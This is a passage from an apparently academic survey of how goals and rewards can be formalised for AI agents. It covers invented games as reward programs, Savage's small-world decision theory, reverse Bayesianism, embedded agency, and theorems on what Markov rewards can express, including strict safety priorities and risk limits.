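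Neither offers evidence about what players learn. Nguyen accepts that someone forced to play only one game would never get this practice. AlphaZero was in that position, since its designers gave it a game and a reward for winning. Nguyen also admits that even a wide variety of games may not prepare people directly for choices about their real ends.

On formalisation, the two are closer than they seem. For Nguyen, the deliberation happens between games, when people choose them and think about them afterwards, and the rules of the games cover neither. Describing an evening of choosing as a larger game, with the available games as moves and the player's enjoyment as the score, would require a way to score enjoyment. If Nguyen had written a formula for his enjoyment before he knew *Galaxy Trucker*, it would have given no points for watching his machine collapse. If he instead rates the evening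 out of ten afterwards, the rating can take the comedy into account, but the environment then gets its score by asking him and contains no account of how he arrives at it.

### Goals written as programs

A formal account could perhaps cover how people make goals as well as how they pursue them. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, tried this with games that people invent. They cite Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Nobody gave him this goal, but it is easy to write as a program that takes a record of his parking and returns the number of different spaces he has used.

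In their experiment, people explored a computer simulation of a child's bedroom and made up a single-player game to play there, with a scoring system. The team translated the descriptions of these games by hand into a small programming language. One participant's game was to throw a ball against a wall and catch it. Its program searches the record of play for a moment when the player holds a ball, then a stretch when the ball moves freely and touches a wall, then a moment when the player holds or touches it again. Each such sequence earns a point.

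The final collection contained 98 games. They had a lot in common, since the five most frequent building blocks of the programs made up 47.5% of all uses. But half of the 126 different building blocks appeared only once. People also seemed to use common sense about objects, since some threw blocks but nobody tried to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a program that invents games. It scores each game's fitness as a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the game's length and whether its parts relate to each other. To find the weights, they made 1,024 damaged versions of each human game by replacing a random piece of its program, and trained the score to rank the originals above the damaged copies. The game-inventing program then changed and recombined games at random, and kept the fittest it found in each of 2,000 categories. The human games fell into only 47 of these categories.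 Half of the 2,000 resulting games scored higher than the median human game.

Another 100 people rated games without knowing where they came from, giving 892 evaluations on seven scales that included fun, creativity and how human-like the game seemed. The team found no significant difference on any scale between human games and machine games from the same categories. This does not show that they are equally good, particularly as the raters did not agree closely with one another. When machine games came from categories that no participant had used, the raters found them harder to understand, less fun and less human-like than the human games.

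In one of those games, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, gaining one point for each correct stack and losing four for each ball in the bin. A sensible player would leave the golf balls alone. Yet the game's fitness was 36.07, almost the same as the 36.15 of a participant's game about throwing balls into a bin. The fitness score measures how much a program resembles the ones people wrote, so it missed this flaw. Across all the games, higher fitness went with more fun but less creativity, probably because the most typical games scored highest.

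The study is good evidence that people's playful goals can be written as programs, including goals nobody had thought of before. It is weaker evidence about goals in general, because the instructions asked for a score and the team left out games that were unclear or needed too much interpretation. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. Participants could also play and revise their games, and the team analysed only the revised version where there was one. Someone who tries her game, finds it dull and moves the bin further away is doing on a small scale what Millgram and Nguyen describe, but the program records only the game she ended up with, not why she preferred it.

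Inventing a goal is different from judging whether it is worth having, so a machine that invents goals also needs a standard for judging them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* explains why the agent's existing values cannot simply provide one. If its goals determine what it values, choosing goals by those values is circular. One common solution is a higher-level criterion that also takes into account how much computation a goal would require. Researchers on curiosity have used others, such as rewarding an agent for finding things it predicts badly or for making progress in learning. All of these are fixed measures, so the same problem arises in choosing the measure. People may have a fixed standard of this kind too, perhaps from evolution, and when they seem to discover a new end, they may be learning what meets that standard. If so, it ought to be possible to write the standard down,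 but nobody has yet done so.

A machine could instead learn to predict people's judgements. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared how people and language models rated 121 games for fun, without defining fun for either. Models that answered directly matched people's ratings poorly. Those that reasoned first did better, but more advanced models were not consistently closer to people's ratings. People also disagreed with each other, and on some games they split into two camps, so even a perfect prediction of the average rating would not show which camp a particular player belonged to.

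A more direct test is to give a capable agent no goal. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) does this with a language-model agent called Eko, in a simulated world that did not exist when the model was trained. Eko has no reward to maximise and no instructions to invent tasks, experiment or play, and the researchers observe whether it does so anyway. They then set it new goals and edit its written notes to find out whether its earlier activities made a difference. If such an agent begins to play, it has generated a goal. It would also have to drop or change some of its goals because of how they turned out to show that it can judge them, as the participants in the bedroom could after trying their games.

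## The view that the possibilities cannot be listed in advance

The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the basis of much of modern decision theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory needs a table of everything a person might do, everything that might be true and what would result in each case. Savage thought people should apply it only where someone could draw up such a table, and he warned that a person who knows exactly what she wants can still overlook something that decides whether she gets it. Many of his successors apply the theory everywhere. Their critics agree with Savage, and some argue that no table for open-ended activity could ever be complete.

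### Savage's omelet

Thomason quotes Savage's example of a man who offers to finish making an omelet. His wife has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth, which may be bad, lies beside it. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Suppose that the egg is good with probability 0.9, that the value of the omelet is the number of eggs in it, and that having to wash a saucer reduces that value by 0.3.

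| Act | Egg is good (0.9) | Egg is bad (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Break it into a saucer | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Throw it away | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The expected value of the saucer is 0.9 × 5.7 + 0.1 × 4.7 = 5.6, so the cook should use the saucer.

Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains the term with two proverbs that Savage quoted. People can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large world they sometimes have to cross a bridge when they come to it. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, adds that Savage thought using his theory outside small worlds would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous".

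Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent, which does not make her probabilities accurate. According to Binmore, Savage still valued consistency, partly because checking for it lets a person test her gut feelings. She asks what she would believe after learning each thing she might learn, and revises her feelings wherever the answers conflict. Savage did this himself in Paris, after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to a puzzle about gambles were inconsistent. But the method requires going through every piece of information that might arrive, and in science nobody can guess what theories people will later consider.

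This affects how people should learn. In a small world, new information only rules out possibilities, and those that remain keep their relative odds, as Bayes' rule requires. Someone who has already considered every possible piece of news has no reason to change those odds when one arrives. In a large world, she will have thought carefully only about the more likely possibilities. After a surprise such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008, Binmore thinks she would be foolish not to reconsider her earlier judgements, and she may then reverse them.

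Binmore does not want to abandon the theory, which he considers as good a modelling tool as any. He also says a game is a small world "almost by definition". By the test of the proverbs, however, chess is a large world for any real player, because nobody can examine every position before the first move. Chess players often overlook a move, but they never lose because of something the rules do not mention, whereas people outside games can fail in both ways.

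### A guest who may be allergic

Suppose the cook is reaching for the saucer when he realises that one of the guests may be allergic to egg. This had not occurred to him before, so his table had no state for it, not even one with a low probability. He cannot use Bayes' rule to work out what to do next, because it only adjusts the probabilities of states already in the table.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such cases. They construct the list of states from the acts and consequences a person has in mind, rather than taking it as given. Each state specifies the consequence each act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence increases this to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two.

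Their example of a new consequence comes from Columbus's voyage. He could allow for shipwreck or turning back on the way to India, but not for finding a continent unknown to Europeans. People can also discover a connection between an act and a consequence they already knew about separately. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water, but the doctors did not suspect the connection.

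According to the rule, the old states keep their relative probabilities when new ones appear:

π(s) / π(s′) = π\*(s) / π\*(s′)

Here s and s′ are any two old states that the person considered possible, and π and π\* give their probabilities before and after the discovery. For the cook, a good egg was nine times as likely as a bad one. If he gives the allergy a probability of 0.2, the remaining 0.8 divides in the same ratio, so the good egg with no allergy gets 0.72 and the bad egg with no allergy gets 0.08. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it moves probability from old states to new ones, whereas Bayes' rule moves it from excluded states to the remaining ones.

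Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. One is that a person's ranking of two acts doesn't change if both have the same result in every new state. The three acts in the omelet problem meet this condition because they all end with the guest eating egg. The allergy therefore lowers their values equally, and using the saucer remains the best of the three.

But the cook should now consider acts that were not in his table. Suppose that making the guest ill has a value of −20 and that he could make soup instead, with a value of 3. The omelet made with the saucer is now worth

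0.72 × 5.7 + 0.08 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.48

so the soup is better. Asking the guest first is better still. If asking costs nothing, its value is 0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.08, because he will make the omelet if there is no allergy and the soup if there is.

The rule gives him neither the 0.2 nor the −20, and his decision depends on both. If he cannot ask, he should make the soup only if the probability of an allergy is above about 0.10. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but they argue that Savage's theory is no better, because it does not determine what probabilities a person should start with. This is a fair reply, but a person using Savage's theory needs starting probabilities only once, while a person using theirs in an open-ended activity would need new ones after every surprise.

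Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that even the part of the rule about old possibilities is wrong. In one of their examples, someone sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Someone else then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This new possibility explains the visit innocently, so he rationally lowers the probability of an affair relative to friendship, which changes the ratio between the two old possibilities.

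A defender can answer that "they are having an affair" meant something different before he thought of the party, so the rule does not apply. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, and conclude that no general rule governs how beliefs should change when people become aware of something new. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by separating two steps. People first revise their picture of what is possible, then extend their probabilities to it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the original theory so that a discovery can rule out old states as well as add new ones. For example, finding a continent in the way rules out sailing straight on to India. None of this work provides a way to make such discoveries.

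### Leaving room for the unknown

People often suspect that they are overlooking something without knowing what it is. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it at anything near the necessary scale, and its supporters admit that most of its side effects are unknown. A policy-maker can add a column headed "??" to her table for whatever she has missed, and give it a probability and a rough value.

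This column can change her decision. Suppose the outcomes she can name have a total probability of 0.9, and spraying is better than not spraying by an average of 10 across them. If the unknown column has a probability of 0.1 and she expects spraying to be worse by 100 there, the overall difference is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and she should not spray. She can therefore refuse an option that looks good in every case she can describe and still maximise expected value.

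The contents of such a column are less clear. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can think about "all other ways the world might be", since that would require some grasp of the complete set. They take the column to stand for a broad class of things that the policy-maker thinks she may have left out. Many ordinary entries in a table are broad in the same way. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without imagining a collision or a swooping magpie. But a person who does not suspect that anything is missing, like the cook before he thought of the allergy, has no reason to add the column.

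They also propose that if a person will become aware of new possibilities but learn nothing else, her probability for something now should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to give it later. Suppose someone planning a day at the beach thinks the weather may be sunny, cloudy or something she has not thought of. She thinks that once she knows what the third possibility is, she is equally likely to give it a probability of 0.1 or 0.5. She should then give it 0.3 now. Otherwise, a bookmaker could offer her bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss.

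The principle requires her present and expected future figures to agree, but it doesn't provide either. Experience can help, because people learn which kinds of situation, such as new technology, tend to produce surprises. Karni and Vierø (2016) built a model in which people's choices reveal how likely they think they are to discover unknown consequences, and how good or bad they expect these to be. A designer could likewise add a state called "something else" to an environment. An agent could then learn to avoid situations that often lead to that state, but it couldn't learn from the description what to do once it was there.

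### The uses of an engine block

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that a designer who keeps adding missing possibilities can never finish. An engine block is made to power a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers or crack coconuts. What people can do with it depends on what else is available and what they want, so the number of its uses is indefinite. The uses also have no natural order. The whole numbers are endless, but adding one always gives the next, whereas knowing that an engine block can crack coconuts does not help anyone derive another use. Roli and his co-authors infer that no procedure can list all the uses. In their view, a program works only with possibilities someone has defined for it, so it cannot discover new uses as organisms do. They conclude that algorithms cannot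 achieve general intelligence.

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, apply the same idea to evolution. They argue that set theory cannot describe affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer an organism, and therefore that no mathematical theory based on sets could deduce how life will evolve. *Naturalizing relevance realization* extends the claim to the mind, arguing that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms pick out what is relevant to them.

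The argument that nobody could list the uses of an engine block in advance is convincing, but it does not show that finding them is uncomputable, which is a precise mathematical claim. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His proof depended on an exact definition of a program. Nobody has defined "a use of an engine block" with similar precision. This vagueness makes the list impossible to write, and it also means that nobody can yet prove that no program could produce it.

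Finding a use for an object also does not require a complete list of its uses. Someone trying to crack a coconut with an engine block needs one idea that works, and can test it by hitting the coconut against the block's corner. A program can also generate and test ideas. *Emergence of Organisms* describes robots that sweep a floor where bumps tend to be near the charging sockets. One robot hits an obstacle, and the collision dents its chassis. The dent happens to fit the bumps, so the robot reaches the sockets faster. No engineer had listed this use of a dent, but a learning program that recorded how long each route took could come to prefer the routes over the bumps without new motors or sensors, provided its existing sensors could tell the routes apart.

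The argument also seems to prove too much. If a computer could in principle simulate the physical processes in a person's brain, as Dreyfus granted in 1965, it could also reproduce the person's discovery that engine blocks can crack coconuts. Anyone who denies this needs a separate reason to think that living things do something no computer could simulate. *Naturalizing relevance realization* looks for one in the way organisms set their own goals and anticipate the results of their actions. The difficulty of listing an object's uses does not establish that claim about biology.

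Mathematics can also handle some situations where the list is incomplete. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) calls the things a person might do or observe "practically unbounded", and suggests that people cope by building a new causal model for each unfamiliar situation. It cites Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard, who in 2020 gave axioms for causal reasoning with an unknown number of variables. Roli and his co-authors therefore have a good argument against any designer who hopes to list every use in advance, but not against every program that might search for a new use.

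### Every task as a sequence of keystrokes

A different reply is that nobody needs to list uses, because the means of acting are already fixed. Everything a person does on a computer, including filing a tax return, designing a bridge and inventing a new kind of business, is a sequence of key presses and mouse movements, so a new use for a spreadsheet requires no new keys. Agents that operate computers already work this way, receiving images of the screen and returning clicks and text. The same reply can also apply to physical work, since a robot has a fixed number of joints and a person a fixed number of muscles.

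The reply is correct that the set of actions is closed and easy to specify. No discovery will reveal a missing action, so the argument about engine blocks does not show that computer work lacks a formal set of actions. Nor does a fixed set of actions prevent novelty, since every novel or proof that anyone will ever type is a sequence of actions from the set.

Most of this set is useless. With 100 keys, there are 100³⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰⁰, sequences of 300 keystrokes, about the length of a short email, and almost all of them are gibberish. Suppose a manager is deciding how to answer a complaint and thinks of a refund or an apology. She could also type an offer of a job to the customer, but the idea never occurs to her. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account without further evidence or reflection. By that standard, the job offer is not among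 the options she is aware of. Someone or something still has to pick out the few sequences worth considering, and a list of keys does not help with that. Language models trained on human writing can do much of this selection.

A fixed keyboard also does not determine what the keystrokes will cause. The same email may keep a customer or start a lawsuit, depending on who reads it and what happened last week. Listing the keystrokes specifies the actions, A, of the Markov decision process, but not the states, S, or the probabilities of what happens next, P. Similarly, the cook could always have made soup, but it had not occurred to him that a guest might be allergic.

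An agent that learns by acting in the real world doesn't need a description of the states or probabilities, because the world supplies the results of its actions. But the designer has then connected the agent to the world without formalising the world, and cannot work out from a description what the agent's actions will do.

### A reasoner inside its own world

An agent connected directly to the world still faces a difficulty that a chess program does not, because it is part of that world and cannot hold a complete model of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, contrasts such an agent with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, affects it only through the controls and could in principle hold a complete model of it in her head. Hutter's AIXI is in the player's position, but people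 and physical machines are inside the world they act on.

Because an agent is part of the world, it cannot hold a full model of it. An agent with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. A world containing only this agent and one coin has up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, because the coin may show heads or tails for each state of the memory. The agent therefore cannot have a separate memory state for every state of the world. It may know a short law that governs everything, but working out what the law implies takes time and memory that are also part of the world.

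The truth may therefore not be among the hypotheses the agent considers. A Bayesian reasoner's predictions eventually become good if one of her hypotheses is true and has a positive probability, but this is not guaranteed if all her hypotheses are false. Suppose a coin is fair, but she considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Chance runs of heads and tails will repeatedly make her nearly certain of one hypothesis and then of the other.

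The other consequence is that nothing in the world marks where the agent ends and its environment begins. A notebook may be part of a person's memory or an object on her desk. The rules of a game specify what each move would lead to, including moves the player will not make. An embedded agent that knows its own program has no such rules for its own choices. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that reasons by proof and must choose between five dollars and ten. If it proves that it will take the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because any "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. They describe how this can lead an agent designed to act on such proofs to take the five.

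Later researchers have made some progress on both difficulties. For incomplete models, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism in 2020. It allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world, such as a coin that lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst case the hypothesis allows. This avoids the endless switching between two false hypotheses. But it can make the agent very cautious, and at least one of its partial hypotheses still has to be true.

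*Cartesian Frames* (2021), by Garrabrant, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, addresses the missing boundary. A frame is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's possibilities as columns and the resulting world in each cell, much like Savage's table for the omelet. The theory allows many frames for the same set of worlds and describes how they are related, without requiring a choice between them. The cook could be the agent in one frame, with his wife as part of the environment, and the couple could be a single agent in another.

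Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tried to find the boundary by experiment in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They treat a system as an agent if it would have adapted its behaviour had its actions affected the world differently. They test for this by changing parts of the system and observing how the other parts respond. But someone first has to choose which variables to measure.

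## What a numerical reward can and cannot express

After deciding where an agent ends and its environment begins, and what the agent can observe and do, a designer still needs a reward that makes it pursue the intended goal. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that every goal has such a reward, and since 2021 researchers have proved theorems about when this is true. The theorems address only whether the reward exists, so a designer may still not know how to write it.

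### Three meanings of "task"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Bob's environment has finitely many states and actions. Alice must use a Markov reward, which depends only on Bob's latest step. To ask whether she can express her task this way, they studied three definitions of a task.

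In one definition of a task, Alice divides Bob's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses this task if every acceptable policy earns the highest expected total and every other policy earns less. In a second definition, she ranks policies more finely, perhaps as excellent, good and terrible, and may leave some unranked. In the third, she ranks trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For example, she might most prefer that Bob reach a goal safely within thirty steps, and next that he reach a halfway point within twenty. A reward expresses either kind of ranking if the totals Bob earns follow Alice's order.

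Abel and colleagues proved that under each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. Some of these failures hardly matter, because Alice would never see the difference. If two policies differ only in a state that Bob never reaches, they behave identically and earn the same total, so no reward can favour one over the other. Other failures involve behaviour that she would see.

### Fish once and pasta once

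Suppose someone can have fish or pasta at lunch and at dinner, and wants each dish once. The main counterexample in the 2021 paper has the same structure, with two states, two actions and the task of using each action in exactly one state.

A Markov reward gives points for each dish at each meal, whatever happens at the other meal. Call the points for fish and pasta at lunch L₁ and L₂, and those at dinner D₁ and D₂. Let V₁₂ be the total for fish at lunch and pasta at dinner, and so on. Then

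V₁₂ + V₂₁ = (L₁ + D₂) + (L₂ + D₁) = (L₁ + D₁) + (L₂ + D₂) = V₁₁ + V₂₂

If both wanted plans earn the highest possible total, M, the two unwanted plans also add up to 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M. Any reward that makes the wanted plans best therefore makes fish twice and pasta twice equally good. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies the dinner points by the same factor in all four plans.

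Alice could require only that each wanted plan beat each unwanted one. This fails too, because the wanted plans would then have a larger sum than the unwanted ones. But the weaker requirement does help with some other tasks. If the visitor would accept anything except pasta twice, a reward of 1 for fish and 0 for pasta gives the acceptable plans totals of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one a total of 0. No reward can make the three acceptable plans equal and still better than pasta twice.

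The visitor's problem is that the state at dinner does not record what he had for lunch. Abel and colleagues give a similar example of a robot on a grid that has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever that is. If the state contains only the robot's position, no Markov reward expresses this task. If the state also records the direction of the robot's first move, a reward of one point for every later step in that direction expresses it. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others fixed the two-action example in 2022 by similarly adding to the state.

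Adding memory can quickly increase the number of states. Recording the robot's first direction turns each square into four states. A task that depended on its last ten moves could need 4¹⁰ states per square, or more than a million.

### Checking whether a reward exists

Alice can calculate a suitable reward, if one exists, instead of searching by trial and error. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, where each weight is how often Bob can expect to take a particular action in a particular state. Requiring one policy to have a higher expected total than another therefore gives a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none do.

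If Alice has listed her acceptable policies, she can find a suitable reward by comparing them only with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because Bob can turn any policy into a best one by changing his action in one state at a time, with each change improving the policy. If no single change leads from an acceptable policy to an equally good or better unacceptable one, the best policy must be acceptable. The time needed to find the reward grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the description of the task, provided that Alice can use any number as a reward. If she may use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem can become NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for every case.

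Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and suitable rewards became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore also occur outside contrived examples. The results don't show how common they are among human goals, since people do not choose their goals by picking policies at random.

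Alice may also want one reward to work in several environments. Suppose two buildings each have a red room and a blue room, with a left and a right button in each room. In both buildings, she wants Bob to press the left button in the red room and the right button in the blue one. In the first building, the left button keeps him where he is and the right button moves him to the other room. Correct behaviour therefore takes him to the red room and keeps him there, so Alice can reward him for being in it. In the second building, the buttons have the opposite effects, so correct behaviour takes him to the blue room and keeps him there, and she would have to reward him for being in that room instead. No single reward based only on which room he is in works for both buildings.

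The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. In this example, Alice could instead reward Bob for pressing the correct button, which would work in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for these richer rewards but do not prove it. They infer that Alice may need to know exactly which environment Bob will be in before she writes his reward. In an open-ended activity, she usually would not know this.

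### Five conditions on preferences

Two years later, Bowling and colleagues started from a person's preferences instead of a given environment. Their theorem concerns preferences between histories, and the environment determines only which histories can happen. They assume that the agent has finitely many possible observations and actions, as it would with a computer screen and a keyboard, but they suspect that the result extends to countably infinite sets.

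Because actions have uncertain results, the person also needs preferences between lotteries, which give each history a probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
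- Independence: the person ranks A and B in the same way when each is one branch of a gamble, provided that the chances and the other branch are the same.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

They proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

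If the reward may depend on the whole history, these four axioms are enough to make the reward hypothesis true. The designer sets the reward for each step to the change in utility that the step brings about. Over three steps, with h₀ as the empty history and h₁, h₂ and h₃ as the histories after each step, the total is

[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃) − u(h₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the agent that maximises total reward also maximises utility. This makes the hypothesis nearly trivial, because the reward only restates the person's preferences one step at a time. This reward can also be impossible to use, because with ten possible actions at each step there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and each might need its own number.

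A Markov reward needs only one number for each kind of step, but it requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose that the same step, t, comes before either of two histories, A and B. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A means t followed by A. Putting t first may reduce the difference between A and B by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. The factor can depend on t but not on what follows. If γ(t) is 1 and t is an hour in a queue, a person with an even chance of an exciting afternoon or a dull one must not care which of them the queue would delay.

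Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ that give

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The value of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Because the discount can vary from step to step, the equation covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue indefinitely. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had proved a similar theorem from the condition that the past should not affect how a person ranks possible futures. Their version also allows discount factors above 1.

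The visitor who wants each dish once has preferences that violate the fifth axiom. At dinner he prefers pasta to fish if he had fish for lunch, and fish to pasta if he had pasta. Since γ(t) cannot be negative, under the axiom lunch can reduce or eliminate the difference in value between two dinners, but it cannot reverse his preference.

### Goods that people cannot compare

Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options, but not unable to compare them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, take up the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some values have no common measure. Chang points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may be incomparable in this way, and so may a walk on the beach and breakfast.

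Improving one option slightly can distinguish indifference from incomparability. Someone who is indifferent between a career as a lawyer and one as a nurse should choose law if it comes with an extra £100 a year. Many people who cannot decide between two careers would still be undecided after such a change. Anyone who remains undecided had not judged the careers equally good, and no single number for each career can represent their view.

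A designer who cannot rank every policy can still give an agent a reward. In Abel and colleagues' 2021 paper, the designer, Alice, could leave some policies unranked, and a reward only had to agree with the comparisons she had made. The reward would then rank the remaining policies in a way she had not chosen. That is harmless if she would accept either result, but the reward then expresses preferences she does not have. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann published a version of utility theory without completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options.

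*Three Dogmas* does not reject the reward hypothesis, and it calls the word "dogma" too harsh for it. It recommends that researchers learn what the five axioms exclude and remain open to other ways of describing goals. It argues more firmly that researchers should give up two other habits: modelling environments in detail without an agreed model of an agent, and treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution.

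In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that the completeness axiom fails for living things. Evolution produces grass and grasshoppers, which live in different ways, and there is no fact about which is better. Organisms survive by being good enough, not by maximising one quantity. This is a persuasive description of evolution, but even if evolution has no goal, a grasshopper or a person could still have a complete ranking of its own options.

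### Safety before everything else

Strict priorities conflict with continuity. Suppose no amount of profit would make a company accept even a slightly higher risk of a fatal accident. It ranks a safe and profitable year above a safe and less profitable one, and both above a fatal accident. Continuity requires some gamble between the profitable year and the accident to be exactly as good as the less profitable year. The company disagrees, because it thinks any chance of the accident makes the gamble worse than the less profitable year.

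Peter Vamplew and colleagues challenged the thesis of *Reward is enough* on related grounds in 2022. They argued, according to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. One alternative is to keep several rewards separate. The visitor to the coast could count fish meals with one reward and pasta meals with another, and require at least one of each. No single Markov reward could express that requirement. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuwa Miura that several Markov rewards can express strictly more than a single one can.

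Shakerinava and colleagues developed an alternative for strict priorities, building on a theorem that the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s. Hausner kept completeness, transitivity and independence but dropped continuity. Utilities then become lists of numbers, which a person compares by their first numbers, moving to the second only if the first are tied, and so on. For an activity with one kind of disaster, two numbers are enough. A disaster has the utility (−1, 0), and any safe outcome has (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. A plan's expected first number is minus its probability of disaster, so a plan with a disaster risk of 0.001 ranks above one with a risk of 0.002, whatever their profits.

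They proved that this approach, with suitable discounting, keeps a convenient property of ordinary rewards: there is always a policy that picks one definite action in each state and is best from every starting state. They also accept that strict priorities may be uncommon in practice, because few real options carry exactly the same risk of disaster. If one route to the airport has a risk of 0.0000010 and another 0.0000011, a traveller with this priority must take the safer route, even if it is ten hours longer. Travel time, the lower priority, would hardly ever affect the decision.

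In a fixed and known environment, a single numerical reward can often imitate a strict priority, such as avoiding disaster before anything else. Suppose that any two policies have total risks of disaster that are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, and that everything else is worth at most 100. A penalty of more than 100,000 for disaster then makes any difference in risk outweigh everything else. But the same penalty may be too small in an environment with finer differences in risk. Scoring risk and other benefits as two separate numbers, and comparing risk first, expresses the priority in every environment without requiring the designer to know which risks can arise.

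### Limits on risk

Other people accept some risk but set a limit. Suppose a company wants the plan with the highest expected profit among those with at most a 2% risk of an accident. A cautious plan earns 50 with no risk, and a bold one earns 100 with a 3% risk. The company prefers the cautious plan because the bold one exceeds the limit.

Now suppose the company first tosses a coin. On heads it closes for the day and earns nothing, and on tails it carries out its plan. The cautious plan now has an expected profit of 25 and no risk. The bold plan has an expected profit of 50 and a risk of 1.5%, which is within the limit, so the company prefers it. The coin toss has reversed the company's preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

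The company can do better still by choosing between the plans at random. If it picks the bold plan with probability 2/3 and the cautious plan otherwise, its risk is exactly 2% and its expected profit is about 83. No single reward could make this mixture better than both plans, because the mixture's expected reward always lies between theirs.

Hamidi and Deacon's argument is stronger here than their argument about completeness. They grant that having many needs, such as food, warmth and water, is not itself a problem, because a fixed formula can combine them into one number. The difficulty comes from needs that act as limits to stay within rather than amounts to increase. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a limit faces the same problem as the company.

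To pursue some aims that involve risk, an agent only needs to remember more about its past. Suppose a freelancer earns either £0 or £20,000 in spring, depending on luck, and can take or refuse another £20,000 of work in autumn. If she cares enough about a steady income, she will take the work only after a bad spring, and so earn £20,000 every year. An agent whose state records only the season cannot follow this policy. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) added a running total of past rewards to the state, which lets an agent pursue several aims of this kind, such as avoiding the worst outcomes or keeping a quantity near a target. They trained one agent to finish the video game Pong with whichever score they specified from a range. They also proved that methods which track only expected reward cannot achieve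 every such aim, even with the running total.

### Keeping options open

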